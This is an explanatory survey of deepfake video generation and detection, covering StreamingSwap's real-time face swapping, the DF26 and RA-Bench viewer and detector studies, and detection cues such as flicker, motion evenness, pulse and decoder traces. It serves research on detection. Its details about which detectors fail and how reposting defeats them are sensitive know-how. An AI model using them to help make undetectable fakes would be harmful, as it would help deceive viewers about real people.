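StreamingSwap runs at just over 20 frames per second on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, compared with 1.8 for DreamID-V. Much of the gain comes from generating only the area around the face, which raised the speed from 2.4 to 6.7 frames per second with almost no loss of quality. Reducing the denoising steps from 25 to 4 raised the speed to 30.3, and reprocessing the history for each window lowered it to 21.2.

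Each window takes 1.8 seconds to process. The network can't start until all 36 target frames of a window have arrived, which takes another 1.8 seconds at 20 frames per second. In a live broadcast, an expression could therefore appear about 3.6 seconds late. Generating one latent frame at a time cuts the processing delay to 0.35 seconds, but it lowers the speed to 11.4 frames per second and makes the head pose less accurate.

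Luo and colleagues report stable results for videos of up to ten minutes. On their set of 200 long videos, they compared StreamingSwap with DreamID-V and two systems that swap each frame separately, Inswapper and BlendFace:

| System | Identity similarity | Pose error | Lighting error | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingSwap | 0.576 | 6.34 | 0.238 | 136.2 |
| Inswapper | 0.723 | 6.70 | 0.248 | 147.0 |
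| BlendFace | 0.533 | 7.17 | 0.306 | 154.1 |
| DreamID-V | 0.715 | 10.83 | 0.489 | 249.4 |

StreamingSwap preserved the target video best, but its swaps resembled the source person much less than Inswapper's did, at least as measured by ArcFace. Inswapper also never takes its own output as input, so it cannot accumulate errors that way. Its weakness is flicker, which FVD may barely detect in videos of faces.

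StreamingSwap's average similarity was 0.576 on long videos and 0.577 on short ones, which is evidence against a severe loss of identity. The average could still hide a decline near the end, and the paper gives no scores by elapsed time. At 24 frames per second, a ten-minute video contains 400 windows, but training covered only five in a row. Luo and colleagues caution that using only four denoising steps may sacrifice some fine visual detail, although the identity and expression scores were slightly better than with 25 steps.

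## DF26: whether people and detectors can still tell

Most of the scores in the earlier tests come from neural networks, and a good score does not mean that a video would fool a viewer. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues tested viewers directly in *DF26*. Their benchmark, published in September 2026, contains 271 real and 2,420 synthetic clips, each showing one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They also ran nine deepfake detectors on it.

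A vision-language model described each real clip from four of its frames, and seven generators made synthetic clips from the same description. The four commercial models, Grok Imagine 1.0, Wan 2.6, Kling 3.0 and Veo 3.1, received only this text. The three open models, Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and LTX 2.3, also made a second version that started from the first frame of the real clip. All clips are silent, last five seconds and measure 1280 by 720 pixels, so neither length nor picture size distinguishes the real clips from the synthetic ones.

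The viewers were volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. In each session, a person judged 30 clips as real or fake and could replay each one up to ten times. The researchers did not tell participants that half the clips were fake. Ten clips came from DF26 and ten each from two other recent datasets, Celeb-DF++ (face swaps and talking faces) and DeepSpeak v2 (mainly lip-syncing and reenactment). The researchers also muted the clips from these two datasets and cut them to five seconds. They collected 232 sessions. They did not record who took part, but estimate from the session times that there were 118 people.

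| Dataset | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64.3% |
| Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 71.3% |

The paper's answers by generator add up to 588 correct out of 1,151 for the DF26 fakes, or 51.1 per cent. The small discrepancy does not change the comparison. Participants recognised real clips about equally often in all three datasets, so the difference between datasets comes from the fakes.

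### What counts as guessing

Participants called 52.6 per cent of the DF26 fakes fake, but only 24.0 per cent of the real clips, so on average they could still tell the two apart to some extent. Shykula and colleagues call 52.6 per cent "barely above chance" because tossing a coin would catch half the fakes, but it would also label half the real clips fake. The paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, is stronger than this result supports.

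Das's report for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, found that US adults recognised about 71 per cent of still images from early Midjourney models as AI-generated, compared with 54 per cent of those from recent models. How close the 54 per cent is to guessing depends on how often the same people call real photographs fake.

Participants in DF26 judged 24 per cent of real clips to be fake, so a fake that looks completely real should be judged fake at about the same rate. When LTX 2.3 started from a real first image, participants recognised 27 of 107 clips as fake, or 25.2 per cent. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 34 per cent, but there is no sign that people could distinguish these clips from real ones.

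| Generator | Recognised, from text alone | Recognised, from a first image |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | – |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | – |
| Kling 3.0 | 58.5% | – |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | – |
| Wan 2.2 | 52.1% | 33.6% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| LTX 2.3 | 45.4% | 25.2% |

Clips from LTX and Wan 2.2 were much harder to recognise as fake when the model was given a first image. The image supplies real skin, lighting and background that the model would otherwise have to generate, and a five-second clip has little time to drift from it. The first image did not make HunyuanVideo's clips any harder to recognise.

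Of the seven models, Grok Imagine had the highest rating on a public leaderboard of video generators, but participants recognised its clips as fake most often, so an attractive video is not necessarily believable.

Viewers' remaining ability to spot fakes would be of little use where fakes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 videos were fake, viewers with DF26's average rates would flag about 5 of the fakes, along with 238 of the 990 real videos.

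### Older face swaps

Some much older methods fooled participants as often as the new generators did. Among the Celeb-DF++ clips, participants recognised as fake 19 of 38 SimSwap videos (50 per cent), 20 of 46 from Inswapper (43 per cent) and 20 of 48 from HifiFace (42 per cent). These results suggest that systems designed around 2020 could already fool roughly half of these viewers in a short silent clip. Each percentage has a margin of error of around 15 points, which is too large to show which of the three methods is the most convincing.

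A face swap has an advantage here because it keeps the real video's background, body and head movement, whereas reenactment has to create the face's movement. Participants recognised 49 of 52 Celeb-DF++ clips made with the reenactment system LivePortrait as fake, but only 77 per cent of the LivePortrait clips in DeepSpeak v2. Recognition evidently depends on the source material and how someone uses the tool, as well as on the tool itself.

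### Why other studies found different rates

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that clips made from a first image were the easiest to recognise. In their study, 87 adults with no professional experience of AI or video production watched 36 silent clips of film scenes, historical footage and nature. Each clip lasted 8 to 12 seconds, and half were real. The study was presented at a design conference in December 2025, so it does not cover the models of 2026.

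The participants recognised as AI-generated 79 per cent of the clips made from a first image, 49 per cent of those in which a model had extended a real video beyond the edges of its frame, and 43 per cent of those made from text. They also called 36 per cent of the real clips AI-generated, so they suspected the text clips only slightly more often than the real ones.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the first image, because a different model made each kind of clip. The first-image clips came from LTX Video, apparently the older, heavily compressed model, and the text clips came from Google's Veo 3. There were also only six clips of each kind, so a single clip with an obvious fault could raise the average by several points, even with 87 people judging. DF26 is better evidence on this question because it compares text and first image within the same model and uses many more clips.

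Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that people are biased towards assuming a video is synthetic. Their averages don't support this as a general rule, since participants answered "AI-generated" slightly less than half the time, although half the clips were AI-generated. The exception was real nature footage, which participants called AI-generated about 52 per cent of the time.

RA-Bench, an August 2026 benchmark that uses footage of wars, disasters, accidents and other public events, produced a result that is harder to reconcile with DF26. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used nine generators to continue the first frames of 1,830 real clips. Twenty students they had trained for the task judged the silent videos as real, generated or uncertain.

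The students recognised 60.3 per cent of the generated videos. Some of the generators were versions of models in DF26, but viewers recognised them far more often:

| | DF26, from a first image | RA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LTX 2.3 recognised | 25.2% | 64.6% |
| Wan 2.2 recognised | 33.6% | 67.5% |
| Real clips called fake | 24.0% | 22.8% |

The two groups were about equally suspicious of real footage, so a general readiness to answer "fake" cannot explain the gap. Both studies used silent clips, so sound cannot explain it either.

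Content probably accounts for part of it. A speaker in a studio moves little, while a crisis scene may contain crowds, smoke, water and vehicles, all of which have to move plausibly. *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025) also suggests that content matters. It uses ASMR videos, which typically show close-up actions such as cutting or tapping. People scored 86 per cent on clips from Wan 2.2 and 81 per cent on those from Veo 3.1 Fast, against 50 per cent for guessing.

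The RA-Bench students also had more practice, since each made almost 2,700 judgements. Their interface could show 16 frames of a video side by side, which makes it easier to notice an object that changes shape between distant moments.

The format of the clips may have helped them too. RA-Bench keeps each generator's own resolution and frame rate, so Wan 2.2's videos have only 832 by 480 pixels and 16 frames per second. Real clips last up to 15 seconds, whereas most generators produced clips of at most eight. Students who saw thousands of videos could have learned, even unconsciously, to associate these properties with real or generated video. DF26 rules out clues from length and resolution by giving every clip the same format.

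Recognition rates still differed greatly between generators within RA-Bench. The students recognised 75.8 per cent of the videos from OmniWeaving, an open model, as generated, but only 45.1 per cent of those from Kling and 40.7 per cent of those from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. All twenty students found the open models' videos easier to recognise than the commercial models' videos. Some students were much more suspicious than others, and individuals recognised between 19 and 88 per cent of the generated videos.

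### What short silent clips leave out

Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, obtained much higher detection rates with sound and longer clips. They tested 80 people in person, 31 of them with normal hearing, on 11- or 23-second close-up videos of politicians and newscasters. The fakes had altered faces, lips, voices or a combination of these. Hearing participants recognised 87.1 per cent of the fakes and called only 11.2 per cent of the real clips fake.

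| Content | Clip length | Viewers | Fakes recognised | Real clips called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person speaking, silent | 5 seconds | About 118, mostly students | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| Film, history and nature, silent | 8–12 seconds | 87 adults | 57% | 36% |
| Crisis footage, silent | 2–15 seconds | 20 trained students | 60.3% | 22.8% |
| Close-ups of speakers, with sound | 11 or 23 seconds | 31 hearing adults | 87.1% | 11.2% |

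The rows also differ in the kinds of fake, but the results for Inswapper can be compared more closely. Across all hearing groups, Pasternak and colleagues' participants recognised 88.6 per cent of the clips with an Inswapper face swap, about twice the rate in Shykula and colleagues' study. Some of these clips also had a fake voice, which gave hearing viewers a second clue.

Sound is not the whole explanation. The study included 17 deaf participants without cochlear implants, who correctly identified 86.8 per cent of the clips in which only the picture was fake, compared with 85.5 per cent for hearing participants. Part of the deaf participants' success came from greater suspicion, since they also called a third of the real clips fake. Even so, they separated real from fake considerably better than the students did with five-second Inswapper clips. Longer clips and close-ups probably helped,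 and having to explain every answer may have helped too.

When only the voice was fake, hearing participants recognised 90.3 per cent of the clips as fake. Deaf participants recognised 41.2 per cent, which was not significantly more than the share of real clips they called fake. They had no usable evidence that the voice was fake, just as DF26's viewers had none in LTX 2.3's picture. Viewers in a silent test cannot judge whether a voice sounds right or whether the lips match the words, so LTX 2.3 and Veo 3.1 might be easier to recognise with sound.

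Five-second clips are also too short to reveal faults that develop slowly in longer videos, such as a drifting identity or teeth that change between smiles. DF26's low recognition rates therefore do not show that a generator could sustain the same quality for a minute.

DF26 also does not test whether a fake looks like a particular person. The people in its text-only clips are based on written descriptions, so viewers cannot notice a wrong nose or smile, as they might with somebody they know. On the other hand, participants in all these studies knew that some clips were fake and looked for signs of it, so people scrolling through a feed may notice less.

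People may also fail to notice their mistakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people judged 72 per cent of deepfakes and 79 per cent of real videos correctly. Their average confidence was almost the same for deepfakes (3.56) and real videos (3.57).

### Detectors on new generators

Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, which contains manipulated faces in otherwise real videos. DFD-FCG reached an AUROC of 94.3 per cent on Celeb-DF++, which has similar fakes, but only 49.8 per cent on DF26, which is no better than guessing. GenD-PE, which scores single frames and averages the results, did best on DF26 with 69.7 per cent, down from 89.9 per cent on Celeb-DF++.

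DFD-FCG's average hides large differences between generators. Its AUROC was 76.5 per cent on HunyuanVideo's text-only clips but 20.5 per cent on Grok Imagine's, which means that it usually rated a Grok clip as less suspicious than a real one. Reversing its scores would correct this but make the HunyuanVideo result worse than chance, and in practice nobody knows in advance which generator made a video.

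Detectors and people also failed on different videos. Eight of the nine detectors scored below 50 per cent on Grok Imagine, whose clips people most easily recognised as fake. Three detectors reached 80 to 84 per cent on the LTX 2.3 clips that people could not distinguish from real footage, so they must have used traces that viewers did not see.

To find out how much of the failure came from old training data, Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on DF26's official statements. They trained each version on one generator's first-image clips and the matching real clips, no more than 71 pairs, and tested it on the studio interviews and direct addresses. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for some of the generators.

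| Tested on | Trained on FaceForensics++ | Trained on HunyuanVideo | Trained on Wan 2.2 | Trained on LTX 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 66.5 | 96.8 | 88.5 | 74.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | 76.6 | 95.6 | 80.5 | 73.0 |
| Wan 2.6 | 88.3 | 93.1 | 87.8 | 74.3 |
| Kling 3.0 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 50.6 | 65.5 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, first image | 68.5 | 83.2 | 67.3 | 50.6 |
| Wan 2.2, first image | 69.1 | 65.8 | 78.4 | 60.4 |
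| LTX 2.3, first image | 86.5 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 78.5 |
| Average over all ten sets | 76.0 | 82.3 | 76.6 | 72.3 |

Training on HunyuanVideo made the detector very good at recognising Grok Imagine and Veo, although the training data included no clips from either. It did not improve detection of Kling, and it made detection of LTX much worse. Training on LTX even lowered the score on new LTX clips of the same kind, perhaps because the training set was so small. Old training data therefore explains much of the failure on some generators, but training on new data from one generator does not reliably improve detection of others.

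Liang and colleagues found the same lack of transfer with seven other detectors. These detectors had AUROC values of 68 to 99 per cent in earlier public tests, but on RA-Bench the average for each generator was between 44 and 57 per cent. The best general-purpose vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged about 63 per cent accuracy on real and generated videos.

One detector's apparent success depended on a shortcut. Skyra, a vision-language model trained to recognise generated video, receives 16 frames with the time of each frame written as text. It recognised 34 per cent of Wan 2.2's videos when their lengths varied and 96 per cent when all of them lasted about five seconds. When Liang and colleagues replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, Skyra's average accuracy across the nine generators fell from 68.5 to 54.4 per cent. In data released with Skyra,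 a length of exactly five seconds is correlated with whether a video is real or generated, so the model had probably learned to use the times as a cue.

Reposting makes detection harder still. Liang and colleagues simulated it by reducing picture quality and frame rate and adding a news badge. Four variants of Skyra and a similar detector, BusterX++, detected on average 46.0 per cent of the generated videos before these changes and 1.4 per cent afterwards, when they classified almost every video as real.

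## The traces that remain in generated video

Three of the detectors tested on DF26 identified generated clips that viewers could not tell from real footage, so a generated video can contain traces that people do not see. Other faults, such as a hand with six fingers, are obvious once someone points them out. The type of fault depends largely on how the video was made. A face swap produced frame by frame tends to flicker, whereas a scene generated as a whole may change too evenly.

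### Faults that a viewer can mark

In *Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), experts examined 3,318 generated videos frame by frame, drawing a box around each fault and noting when it began and ended. Their dataset, DeeptraceReward, contains 4,334 faults. On average, the faults lasted 4.0 seconds and the videos 5.7 seconds, so most faults were more than momentary glitches. For 6.0 per cent of the videos, the experts could not tell whether AI had made them.

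That figure is lower than it would be in ordinary viewing. The annotators could study every frame, and the researchers had removed nearly motionless videos because faults are rare in them. About 80 per cent of the marks are on videos from Pika 1.5 and Kling 1.0, two generators from 2024.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Skyra*, showed 25 trained annotators each generated video next to the real one it was based on. The annotators marked the fault and the matching place in the real video, which helps to separate errors of generation from ordinary compression damage. The two datasets include these faults:

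| Fault | Example | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted shape | An arm bends like rubber | A small moving region adds little to the flow-matching loss |
| Extra or missing parts | A hand has three or six fingers | Several positions of the hand fit the same noisy input |
| Merging | Two dancers become one shape | One position in the latent covers parts of both bodies |
| Passing through | A barbell moves through a person's head | No loss term measures whether objects are solid |
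| Changed identity | A face disappears and returns with other features | The generator has to guess the hidden face again |
| Sudden blur | A face loses definition mid-conversation | Squared error favours an average where movement is hard to predict |

The causes are inferences from the losses described earlier, since neither team trained generators to test them.

Li and colleagues also counted the faults that their detector, Skyra, reported on their test set, ViF-Bench. Violations of physics or common sense made up 82.8 per cent. Distorted shapes were the most common single type, at 15.2 per cent, while jittering texture accounted for only 3.1 per cent. These percentages don't show how often each fault occurs. Skyra receives 16 frames, about a third of a second apart and reduced to 256 pixels on the shorter side, so it can hardly register pores or rapid flicker, and Li and colleagues warn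 that its explanations may be partly invented.

A detector can also classify a video correctly without locating the fault. Fu and colleagues trained a model on their marks, and it classified 99.4 per cent of test videos correctly. Yet its boxes overlapped poorly with the experts' boxes, sharing on average only 32.6 per cent of the total area they covered. The model may have used other differences between the real and generated videos, since the real ones came from a separate collection and had a lower average resolution.

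Face swaps have a visible edge where the program blends the new face into the old frame, and a detector called Face X-ray looks for it. *Exploring Temporal Coherence for More General Video Face Forgery Detection* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2021) compiles results in which Face X-ray's AUROC was 92.8 per cent on FaceShifter swaps but 65.5 per cent on an early version of the DFDC dataset. A video generated entirely from text has no such edge, but StreamingSwap generates only the area around the face and still has to join it to the rest of the picture.

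### Flicker between frames

Zheng, Bao and colleagues suspected that ordinary video detectors made little use of the flicker in frame-by-frame face swaps because blending edges and blur were easier to learn.

Their network, FTCN, makes those easier clues hard to use. It limits each 3D convolution to a single position in the picture but keeps its extent in time, so the network mainly learns how each point changes over 32 frames. A small transformer then looks for slower changes, such as a mole that gradually disappears.

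They trained several versions on videos from one reenactment method, Face2Face, and tested them on all four methods in FaceForensics++:

| Network | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Convolutions in space and time | 90.3% |
| Convolutions in space only | 77.7% |
| Convolutions in time only | 97.5% |
| Time only, with the pixels shuffled | 95.8% |
| Time only, with the transformer | 98.9% |

In the fourth version, the program rearranged the pixels in the same way in every frame. This made the picture unrecognisable but preserved how each pixel changed over time. The score hardly fell, which is strong evidence that the network relied on those changes. Clip length also mattered. The time-only network scored 87.7 per cent when given eight frames instead of 32.

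*AltFreezing for More General Video Face Forgery Detection* (2023) argues that a detector without spatial information may generalise less well, and trains its own detector on both spatial and temporal evidence. The practical difference was small in a later comparison, *Beyond Spatial Frequency* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025). AltFreezing averaged 91.1 per cent and FTCN 90.6 across five datasets that neither had trained on.

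Kim and colleagues measure flicker more directly. Their program first subtracts a smoothed copy of each frame, which removes large areas of even brightness and leaves fine detail. It then takes the 32 values $v_0,\dots,v_{31}$ of one pixel over time and computes a Fourier transform, which splits them into regular oscillations:

$$F(k) = \left|\sum_{n=0}^{31} v_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/32}\right|$$

$F(k)$ is the strength of the oscillation that completes $k$ cycles in the clip. A detail that never changes contributes only to $F(0)$. One that brightens and darkens once every four frames contributes to $F(8)$, which corresponds to 6.25 cycles per second at 25 frames per second. Earlier frequency-based detectors transformed each frame across its width and height and then stacked the results, so they picked up fine patterns within a frame but missed how often a single pixel brightened and darkened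 over time.

To locate the flicker, Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers on small patches of the face, using three of the four methods in FaceForensics++ for training and the fourth for testing. The patch around the left eye averaged 93.2 per cent, better than the whole face at 90.3. The right eye averaged only 87.5, so eyes in general are not the best region. The best region depended on the method. For NeuralTextures, the lips gave 96.4 per cent, but for FaceSwap they gave 59.4, against 85.8 for the left eye. The full detector therefore learns which five regions to examine.

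This trace is now much less useful for detecting fully synthetic video. In tests by Shykula and colleagues, the temporal-frequency detector had an AUROC of 92.3 per cent on Celeb-DF++ but 63.1 per cent on DF26. It scored 70.5 per cent on the open generators and 48.3 per cent on the commercial ones, which is no better than guessing. A likely reason is that these generators produce all the frames of a short clip together, which removes the original cause of the flicker.

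### Motion that changes too evenly

In *D3*, Zheng, Suo and colleagues (2025) looked for the opposite fault. They argue that generators make changes in speed too even. Real movement speeds up and slows down irregularly as people, objects and the camera respond to many forces.

Their method needs no training. It samples up to two seconds of video at eight frames per second and uses a pretrained network to turn each frame into a list of features, $z_k$. It then measures how far the features move at each step and how much that distance differs from the previous one:

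$$d_k = \lVert z_{k+1}-z_k\rVert, \qquad a_k = d_k - d_{k-1}$$

The score is the standard deviation of the differences $a_k$, and a low score is treated as evidence that the video was generated. If the distances are 2, 2, 2 and 2, all the differences are 0 and so is the score. If the distances are 2, 4, 1 and 3, the differences are 2, −3 and 2, and the score is about 2.4.

On GenVideo, which has ten sources of generated video, D3 reached an average precision of 98.5 per cent. Like AUROC, average precision is higher when a detector ranks generated videos above real ones, and 100 is perfect. Using the variation in $d_k$ instead of $a_k$ lowered the score to 95.7 per cent on GenVideo, and from 98.9 to 86.4 per cent on a second collection. D3 failed on clips from Text2Video-Zero, scoring 45.1 per cent. These clips resemble a series of chaotic images, so they change irregularly and D3 mistakes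 them for real videos.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency with other measurements in *MTOR*, a later detector. They compared each frame's average features with the next frame's, matched small patches between neighbouring frames, and compared every frame with the rest of the video. On GenVideo, consecutive frames were more similar in generated videos than in real ones, and the similarity varied less. These measurements alone gave an average AUROC of 94.6 per cent over five collections with 46 generator variants.

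Generated video may appear too even partly because it moves too little. If everything in a clip moves half as far, D3's distances and score are also halved, even if the rhythm of the movement is natural. According to Li and colleagues, GenVideo contains nearly static clips from outdated generators. Neither D3 nor MTOR's comparison of real and generated videos corrects for the amount of movement, so clips with little movement could account for part of the gap.

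### Paths that bend

ReStraV seems to contradict these results. Internò, Geirhos and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening*, treat a video as a path through the features of DINOv2, with one point for each of 24 frames from a two-second window. They measure how sharply the path turns:

$$\theta_i = \arccos\frac{\Delta z_i\cdot\Delta z_{i+1}}{\lVert\Delta z_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta z_{i+1}\rVert}, \qquad \Delta z_i = z_{i+1}-z_i$$

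An angle of 0 degrees means the features keep changing in the same direction, and 180 degrees means they reverse direction. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that the visual system turns the complicated changes in natural scenes into straighter paths because these are easier to predict.

In DINOv2's features, the average curvature of generated videos was 45 degrees higher than that of real videos. A small classifier that used the angles and step lengths reached an AUROC of 98.6 per cent on 50,000 real and 50,000 generated videos. Internò and colleagues describe the generated motion as irregular, which seems to be the opposite of D3's finding.

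The two methods measure different things, though. D3 uses only the length of each step, while curvature uses only its direction. Some simple paths show how far apart the two can be:

| Path through the features | D3 score | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps straight ahead | 0 | 0° |
| Unequal steps straight ahead | high | 0° |
| Equal jumps back and forth between two pictures | 0 | 180° |
| A still picture with small independent errors in each frame | about 0 | about 120° |

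Violent flicker between two pictures is perfectly regular by D3's standard and as crooked as possible by ReStraV's. The last row shows that a high curvature doesn't require visible jumps. Suppose the scene moves the features by a length $m$ at every step, always in the same direction, and each frame adds an unrelated error of length $e$. The angle is then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{m^2-e^2}{m^2+2e^2}$$

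If the movement is four times as large as the error, the angle is 34 degrees. Halving the movement while the error stays the same raises the angle to 60 degrees. Less movement therefore lowers D3's score and raises the curvature.

Low movement is probably not the whole explanation. It would shorten the steps, but the sign of the statistical test that Internò and colleagues report implies that generated videos took longer steps on average. Larger errors in each frame would both lengthen the steps and bend the path. Wang and colleagues found that neighbouring frames were more alike in GenVideo's generated videos than in real ones, so the average size of the changes seems to depend on the videos or on how researchers measure it. The results are compatible if the changes between frames in generated video are often too even in size and too erratic in direction.

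Whether real or generated videos have higher curvature also depends on the network. Of the 14 networks that Internò and colleagues compared, those modelled on early human vision gave real videos the higher curvature. Curvature values computed from raw pixels largely overlapped for real and generated videos. *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) shows that even a real video of a person walking with a kite follows a very jagged path in DINOv2's features. Curvature is useful for telling collections of videos apart, but it does not measure how jerky a video looks.

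Frame-by-frame face swaps usually change too much from one frame to the next, while fully generated scenes often change by too even an amount. This could explain why detectors trained on face swaps sometimes rank synthetic clips as less suspicious than real ones. A detector that has learned to associate fluctuation with fakes would rate an unusually even clip as less suspicious than a real video with camera shake. The evidence for overly even motion comes mostly from generators at least two years old and from general scenes instead of talking faces, so it may not hold for the models in DF26.

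### The pulse in the skin

Each heartbeat sends more blood into the face, and the skin absorbs slightly more light, especially green. The change is too small to see, but a program can measure it by averaging the colour over a large area of skin in every frame and looking for a regular rhythm. For example, if the pulse changes the green value by half a step on the 0 to 255 scale, random noise of two steps per pixel would hide it in any single pixel. Averaging 10,000 pixels reduces that noise to 0.02 steps, far less than the change from the pulse, as long as the noise in each pixel is independent.

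Training does little to make a generator learn this signal. An error of half a step gives a squared error of about 0.000004, roughly 650 times smaller than the error from the missing skin texture in the earlier example of structural similarity. Researchers therefore hoped that deepfakes would lack a pulse, or would have one that made no sense.

Seibold and colleagues showed in *High-Quality Deepfakes Have a Heart!* (2025) that a swapped face can carry over the heartbeat of the person in the target video. The losses train the network to keep the target's lighting, which includes the slight, regular changes in the light on the skin caused by the pulse. A system that preserves the target video more closely is therefore more likely to preserve the pulse.

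A heartbeat is therefore no longer evidence that a face is real. A detector could still check whether the pulse spreads across the face as blood flow should, but this is harder to measure. The finding also does not cover video generated from text alone, which has no filmed person whose pulse could carry over.

Short clips make it difficult to test for a pulse. A five-second clip contains six beats at 72 beats per minute, and a simple Fourier transform of it can only separate rates that differ by about 12 beats per minute or more. A missing pulse is also weak evidence that a video is fake, because video compression discards small colour changes first.

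### Traces of the decoder

Each time a decoder enlarges its grid of numbers, it fills in new positions from the same few values, so neighbouring pixels can be more closely or more regularly related than in camera footage. This trace is mostly too weak to see, but StyleGAN2's texture sticking and PixelUMM's faint block edges are related artifacts that are visible.

A detector trained on the traces of one generator can work well on some other generators and fail on the rest, presumably because different decoders leave different patterns. Zheng, Suo and colleagues trained NPR, a detector that examines relations between neighbouring pixels, on videos from Pika and tested it on GenVideo. Its average precision was 97.0 per cent on videos from Crafter and 96.8 per cent on those from MoonValley, but 22.4 per cent for LaVie and 21.6 per cent for Show-1.

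Even a reliable decoder trace would show only that a network produced the pixels, which does not prove that the video is fake. If someone passed real footage through the same autoencoder, for instance to enlarge or repair it, the result could contain the same pattern.

Many detectors shrink a video before they analyse it, which blends neighbouring pixels and weakens the traces left by generation. *Preserving Forgery Artifacts* (2026) therefore analyses video at its native size, and reports an average AUROC of 97.6 per cent across a range of generators. In *Seeing What Matters*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) argue that existing detectors often generalise poorly, so developers have to steer a detector towards the relevant evidence during training.

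### How compression and file formats mislead detectors

Video compression stores most frames as changes from other frames and rounds away small differences. This can erase faint traces of generation and add compression artifacts, such as block edges, smeared skin or a slight jump whenever the file stores a complete new frame. Kim and colleagues found that their temporal-frequency detector performed well under light compression but lost much of its accuracy at the heaviest levels.

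Compression can also make real videos look fake. When Li and colleagues applied JPEG compression to ViF-Bench, Skyra still detected 88 to 89 per cent of the generated videos, but its overall accuracy fell from 91.0 to 80.8 per cent. Because half the test videos are real, the share of real videos it wrongly flagged must have risen from about 6 to 27 per cent. Skyra's annotators had compared each fake with a real video partly to prevent this confusion. In RA-Bench, simulated reposting instead led Skyra to classify almost every video as real, so the direction of the error depends on the processing.

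D3 was steadier under the same kind of compression, but only with a suitable feature network. At JPEG quality 60, its average precision on GenVideo fell from 98.5 to 94.5 per cent with X-CLIP, a network trained on video, and from 97.8 to 78.8 per cent with one version of CLIP. These tests compressed individual frames, which is simpler than the compression video platforms use.

Differences between collections of real and generated video can be just as misleading. Li and colleagues report that the real videos in several older datasets are two to three times as long as the generated ones, with a similar gap in frame rate.

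Generated videos may also differ from real ones in subject matter. In a test on GenVideo, Wang and colleagues gave a classifier only a written description of each video, produced by another model, and the classifier reached an AUROC of 92.8 per cent. They take this as a sign that descriptions contain useful evidence, and some may mention visible faults. But the classifier could have got the same result if the real and generated videos showed different things, and that advantage would disappear with a fake that copies an ordinary news clip.

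DF26's matched descriptions and uniform format, which includes H.264 compression, avoid much of this problem, but the clips still have different histories. Some of the real clips were scaled down from a larger size, and most had probably been compressed before they entered the collections that Shykula and colleagues used. Traces of that earlier processing could survive the final conversion, and a detector trained on these clips could learn to recognise old web video instead of real people.
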